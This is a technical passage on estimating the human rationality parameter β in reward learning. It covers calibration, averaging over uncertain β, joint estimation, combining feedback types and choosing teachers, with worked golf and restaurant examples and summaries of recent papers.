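The researcher could show the golf teacher two swings she likes equally, plus a near-copy of the first. The softmax rule predicts that she will choose the second swing a third of the time, down from half. If she treats the first swing and its near-copy as one option, she will still choose the second half the time. About 50 answers would typically favour the correct prediction by 20 to 1.

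A teacher who fails this test may still give useful comparisons, but her demonstrations are harder to interpret because each one is a choice among a huge number of nearly identical trajectories. Pitis mentions a standard remedy, the nested logit model, in which a person first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within that group. Each group can have its own β, and another parameter governs the choice between groups. The researcher must then estimate several numbers instead of one and decide in advance which trajectories the teacher would regard as the same.

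## Using an uncertain estimate in reward inference

Suppose the golf teacher has finished a calibration session and shown no sign of systematic bias. She got 16 of 20 comparisons right, so the best estimate of her β is 1.4, but anything from about 0.34 to 2.4 is plausible. The researcher still has to decide how the robot should use such an uncertain estimate.

| What the robot does | What this assumes | Cost | When it fails |
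|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts the best estimate | The estimate is accurate | Calibration only | β is really lower, so the robot stops asking too soon |
| Inserts a low value | Extra questions are cheap | More questions | The robot compares teachers or picks its own questions |
| Averages over a distribution for β | The distribution covers the truth | More computation | The distribution is too narrow |
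| Estimates β and the reward together | Something fixes the unit | Many more answers | The model of β leaves something out |
| Uses only the ratios between teachers | They all want the same thing | Every teacher must answer similar questions | Someone with unusual taste looks unreliable |
| Uses one β per feedback type | Each type has a steady β | One calibration per type | The robot badly overrates one type |
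| Uses one β per question | A rule can predict β | The rule needs its own evidence | The rule is wrong about what the teacher attends to |

### Inserting a single number

The easiest option is to set β to 1.4. If the teacher's β is really 0.34, a robot that stops asking once it is 95% sure will be wrong 27% of the time when comparing swings that differ by one unit.

Using 0.34 avoids this, but if her β is 1.4, the robot asks about 15 questions on such a pair instead of five. The extra questions add up over hundreds of pairs, and a low value gives no protection when the robot weighs one teacher against another.

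### Averaging over β

Averaging lets the robot use the whole range. Take the teacher who picks A three times and B once. A robot that assumed a β of 0.5 gave "A is better by 1" a probability of 0.73, and one that assumed 3 gave it 0.998. Now suppose the robot thinks the two values of β are equally likely. There are four combinations of β and reward, and each gives her answers a different probability:

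| | A is better by 1 | B is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| β = 3 | 0.041 | 0.0001 |

All four combinations started out equally likely, so the probability that A is better is the left-hand column's share of the total, which is 0.80.

This is much closer to 0.73 than to 0.998 because her answers are also evidence about β. If the three choices of A come first, they raise the probability that her β is 3 from 0.5 to 0.75. But a teacher with a β of 3 would rarely contradict herself on this pair, so her one choice of B lowers that probability to 0.25. The robot therefore gives 0.73 three times the weight of 0.998. If she had picked A all four times, the probability that her β is 3 would have risen to 0.83, and the probability that A is better would have risen to 0.98.

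Two shortcuts give different answers. Using the average β of 1.75 gives 0.97, because the odds grow exponentially with β. Averaging the two conclusions with equal weights gives 0.86, because it ignores the evidence the B provides about her β.

The robot can learn about β here only because the swings differ in reward by one unit under both hypotheses. Otherwise, her inconsistency might just mean that the swings were close in reward.

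Averaging also gives an error rate that is correct across all teachers but not for each one. This robot becomes 95% sure after three identical answers. Three identical answers are almost never wrong if the teacher's β is 3, but they are wrong 18% of the time if it is 0.5.

The distribution should include every source of doubt about β, not just the standard error from calibration. With 230 well-chosen questions, that error is only 10%. But in the earlier example, where calibration and teaching correlated at 0.35, a teacher's β while teaching was 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.94, or 35% of the mean.

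### Estimating β and the reward together

A researcher without a calibration task can try to learn β from the teaching answers themselves. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that searches for the utility function and error size that together make a person's choices most probable. It assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which produces the softmax rule with an error size of 1/β. It also uses what the researcher already knows about the person's attitude to risk. Researchers often set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and a convention like this can supply the unit of utility.

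*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) considers several teachers who share a reward. It estimates the ratios between their β values together with the rewards, without calibration data, and reports that agents trained on the resulting rewards performed better.

The ratios can still be imprecise. If two teachers with β values of 3 and 1 each answer 100 comparisons between swings that differ by one unit, the standard error of the ratio is about 27%. In the earlier example, the careful teacher picked A once and the hasty one picked B twice, so a robot would reverse its conclusion if it estimated the ratio at less than 2, which would happen about one time in 20.

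Fitting a single β to everyone doesn't avoid the problem. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato et al., 2023) cites a proof that no single softmax model can reproduce a mixture of softmax teachers. For example, if half the answers come from teachers with a β of 0.5 and half from those with a β of 3, the group appears to have a β of 1.6 on pairs that differ by half a unit of reward, 1.3 at one unit and 0.8 at three. A model with one β can fit these answers only by shrinking the large differences in reward.

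Preference training for language models commonly treats everyone who gives feedback as one teacher. Freedman and colleagues point to three well-known projects that did so even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If all the disagreement were random error and every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, each person would pick the better answer 76% to 87% of the time. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, which no value of β can represent.

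### Predicting β from facts about the person

The method of Liu and colleagues learns how β depends on facts about each annotator, with a known term to fix the unit. Since β multiplies the reward, a search over both at once can get stuck on a poor solution. But if the algorithm holds everyone's β fixed, finding the best reward is an ordinary problem without false peaks, and the same is true of finding β when the reward is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

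1. Start with a guess at the reward weights and at the weights that determine β.
2. Hold the β weights fixed and adjust the reward weights slightly, in the direction that makes the observed answers more probable.
3. Hold the new reward weights fixed and adjust the β weights in the same way.
4. Repeat until neither set changes much.
5. Measure how sharply the likelihood bends around the solution, and use this to calculate a confidence interval for each reward.

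The interval is generally wider than it would be if β were known, because some of the evidence goes into estimating β. (The update formulas as printed leave out the known term, presumably by mistake, since the unit would be arbitrary without it.)

The squared error provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the algorithm starts close to the true weights. Nobody can check that condition with real data.

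In simulations with three reward weights and two β weights, the 95% intervals contained the true weights 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. But with 600 comparisons, the intervals extended an average of 0.63 on either side of the estimate, while the true weights lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Even in this small problem, 600 comparisons would often be too few to tell whether a weight was positive.

Liu and colleagues then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored language models' answers. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. The table shows how some characteristics changed the estimated β relative to a baseline group.

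| Characteristic | Change in β | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the US | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

These intervals are probably much too narrow, because the formula treats all the comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 of them. The interpretation is also doubtful, because the model assumes that people in 75 countries want the same answers. The higher β for Americans may only mean that the shared reward fits American tastes better.

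The uncertainty in the rewards can itself help in choosing between answers. Liu and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. From up to 128 of these, they chose the answer whose reward interval had the highest lower end, instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. They then scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model, which they treated as the standard. Using the lower end raised the average score by 0.7% to 2.2%, depending on how many answers there were to choose from. Together, this rule and three variants of it beat choosing by estimated reward in 17 of 20 comparisons. These experiments don't compare the method with one that gives everyone the same β, so they don't show how much the model of rationality contributed.

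They also used the intervals to compare two language models on the 805 prompts, counting a tie whenever the interval for the difference in reward included zero. One model had only six more wins than losses. But the method treats the errors in the two rewards as independent, although both rewards come from the same fitted weights. An error that raises both rewards equally doesn't change which answer gets the higher reward, so the intervals are probably too wide and produce too many ties.

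### Combining feedback types

A robot that learns from comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals has a similar problem with a single teacher. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of six feedback types and combined them in an ensemble, which leaves open how to put the separate rewards on one scale. The variational method of Baur and colleagues learns one reward from everything:

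1. A neural network takes a situation and an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward.
2. The algorithm draws possible rewards from these distributions.
3. A second network estimates how much reward each action eventually leads to, which the formulas for demonstrations and stop signals require.
4. For each feedback type, a formula gives the log-probability of what the teacher did if the drawn rewards were true. The algorithm adds these up.
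5. It subtracts a penalty if the reward distribution strays from a prior centred on zero, and another if the two networks contradict each other.
6. It adjusts both networks to increase the total, and repeats.

The method is called variational because it looks for the simple distribution that best approximates the exact distribution over rewards. On small grids, it took about five seconds, compared with about 155 for a standard sampling method, and its results were as good or better.

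On the scale where a robot trained on the true reward scores 100, learning from all four feedback types together scored 100 on the cliff grid, while averaging separately trained reward models scored 55. But adding feedback types didn't always help. In Lunar Lander, all four types together scored 94, compared with 116 for demonstrations alone. When Baur and colleagues limited the total feedback on the cliff grid to 64 pieces, all four types together scored 62, compared with 99 for the best pair.

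The method treats every β as known. In the main experiments, the robot used the same values that had generated the simulated feedback. The resulting variances therefore measure uncertainty about the reward, assuming the β values are right. With a human teacher, these variances would be too small because they leave out the uncertainty in β.

Baur and colleagues mention that the robot could also infer the noise parameters, though their experiments keep them fixed. This should be possible in principle because their formula for ratings has no β and assumes a fixed amount of noise in every rating. That noise can serve as the unit of reward, and the data could then determine the β for comparisons and demonstrations. But if a teacher grew careless with her ratings, her rewards would seem smaller and the β for her other feedback would seem higher.

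Without such an anchor, the researcher can calibrate each feedback type separately, as Ghosal and colleagues did. Demonstrations need the most care, because overestimating their β did the most damage in Baur's tests.

### A different β for each question

β can also vary within one feedback type. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function of the situation, so a driver could be reliable on an open road and erratic at junctions. Its results are preliminary, and the data can't determine such a function without further assumptions. If someone chooses at random at a junction, either her β is low there or the options are equally good, and her choices at that junction fit both explanations.

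Merker and colleagues deal with this by controlling what the teacher attends to. Their coffee-carrying robot works out from demonstrations which features the teacher neglected, such as the distance to a person. It discards what the demonstrations suggested about those features and asks comparisons that focus on them. It can also tell her which features to concentrate on. Each feature has its own β in each question:

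log-odds of A = sum over features of β × weight × (A's value − B's value)

If the robot has asked the teacher to focus on the distance to the person, it gives that feature a positive β and every other feature a β of 0.

In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved the robot's score by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. But in that study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, a robot that wrongly put a feature on the list discarded good evidence and needed more answers to replace it.

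Setting the other β values to 0 also has a drawback, because answers about one feature carry no information about how to balance it against the rest. Simulated robots that relied on such answers sometimes got worse as they asked more questions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which suggests that the others still influenced her answers. Horter and colleagues also vary β from one comparison to the next, but their values depend on the person's answer and work more like weights on the data.

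### Choosing whom to ask

A robot with several teachers can also use β to decide whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational teacher is often more informative than the most rational one. A perfect teacher always picks the better of two restaurants, however small the difference, so the robot can't learn from her choices how much better it is. If the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can infer the size of the difference from how often she makes them.

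In a simulation, a robot asked 100 questions about restaurants and had 21 teachers to choose from, with β values from 0 to 4. It learned the reward more accurately when it picked the teacher whose answer it expected to be most useful than when it always asked the most rational teacher. When choosing by usefulness, it began with highly rational teachers to find out which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

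Few of these teachers were very noisy in practice, because the rewards were on a large scale. Two random restaurants often differed by 20 units or more, and with a difference of 20, even the second-noisiest teacher (β = 0.2) picks the better one 98% of the time.

The robot also knew every β exactly, which Barnett and colleagues list as a limitation. The limitation is serious because a robot that doesn't know a teacher's β can't infer the size of the difference from her mistakes.

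Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for asking teachers questions. At each step, their robot plans several steps ahead and either acts on what it knows or chooses a teacher to ask. They call it unrealistic to assume that β is known, and include a way to estimate it from preference data. In one of their examples, three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50 compare types of research paper. Differences this large would show up after a few questions, so a rough estimate of β would be enough. Choosing between teachers with β values of 2 and 3 would require a much more precise estimate.

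### A procedure for working with an uncertain β

A researcher can combine these methods with the earlier checks as follows:

1. Decide whether β matters. If one teacher gives one type of feedback, and the robot only has to rank options using a reward that can take any size, a default value will do.
2. Fix the unit of reward, and keep it the same in calibration and teaching.
3. Simulate teachers across the plausible range of β, using the planned number of questions. Check how far the estimates miss, and how often the misses change the robot's decision.
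4. Calibrate each teacher on each feedback type, in a task that resembles the teaching task.
5. Retest some of the teachers after a delay as long as the robot will rely on the estimate. Record changes in the average as well as changes in individuals.
6. Check transfer with a second task whose reward is known, and widen the range of β to cover the errors.
7. Rerun the inference across that range. Change each teacher's β separately, since changing them all by the same factor can hide a reversal. If calibration revealed a bias, vary its size too.
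8. Act only on conclusions that hold throughout the range.

Suppose the careful teacher's β could be anywhere from 2 to 4 and the hasty teacher's from 0.7 to 1.5. The careful teacher has picked A once, and the hasty one has picked B twice. If the swings differ by one unit, the probability that A is better ranges from 0.27, when the careful teacher's β is 2 and the hasty one's is 1.5, to 0.93, when they are 4 and 0.7. The robot shouldn't act on either figure. If the careful teacher picks A twice more, the lowest probability rises to 0.95, and the robot can choose A without knowing exactly how rational either teacher is. If the range still includes 0.5 after further answers, the robot can ask the teachers to discuss the two swings, or look for a third swing that does well whether A or B is better.
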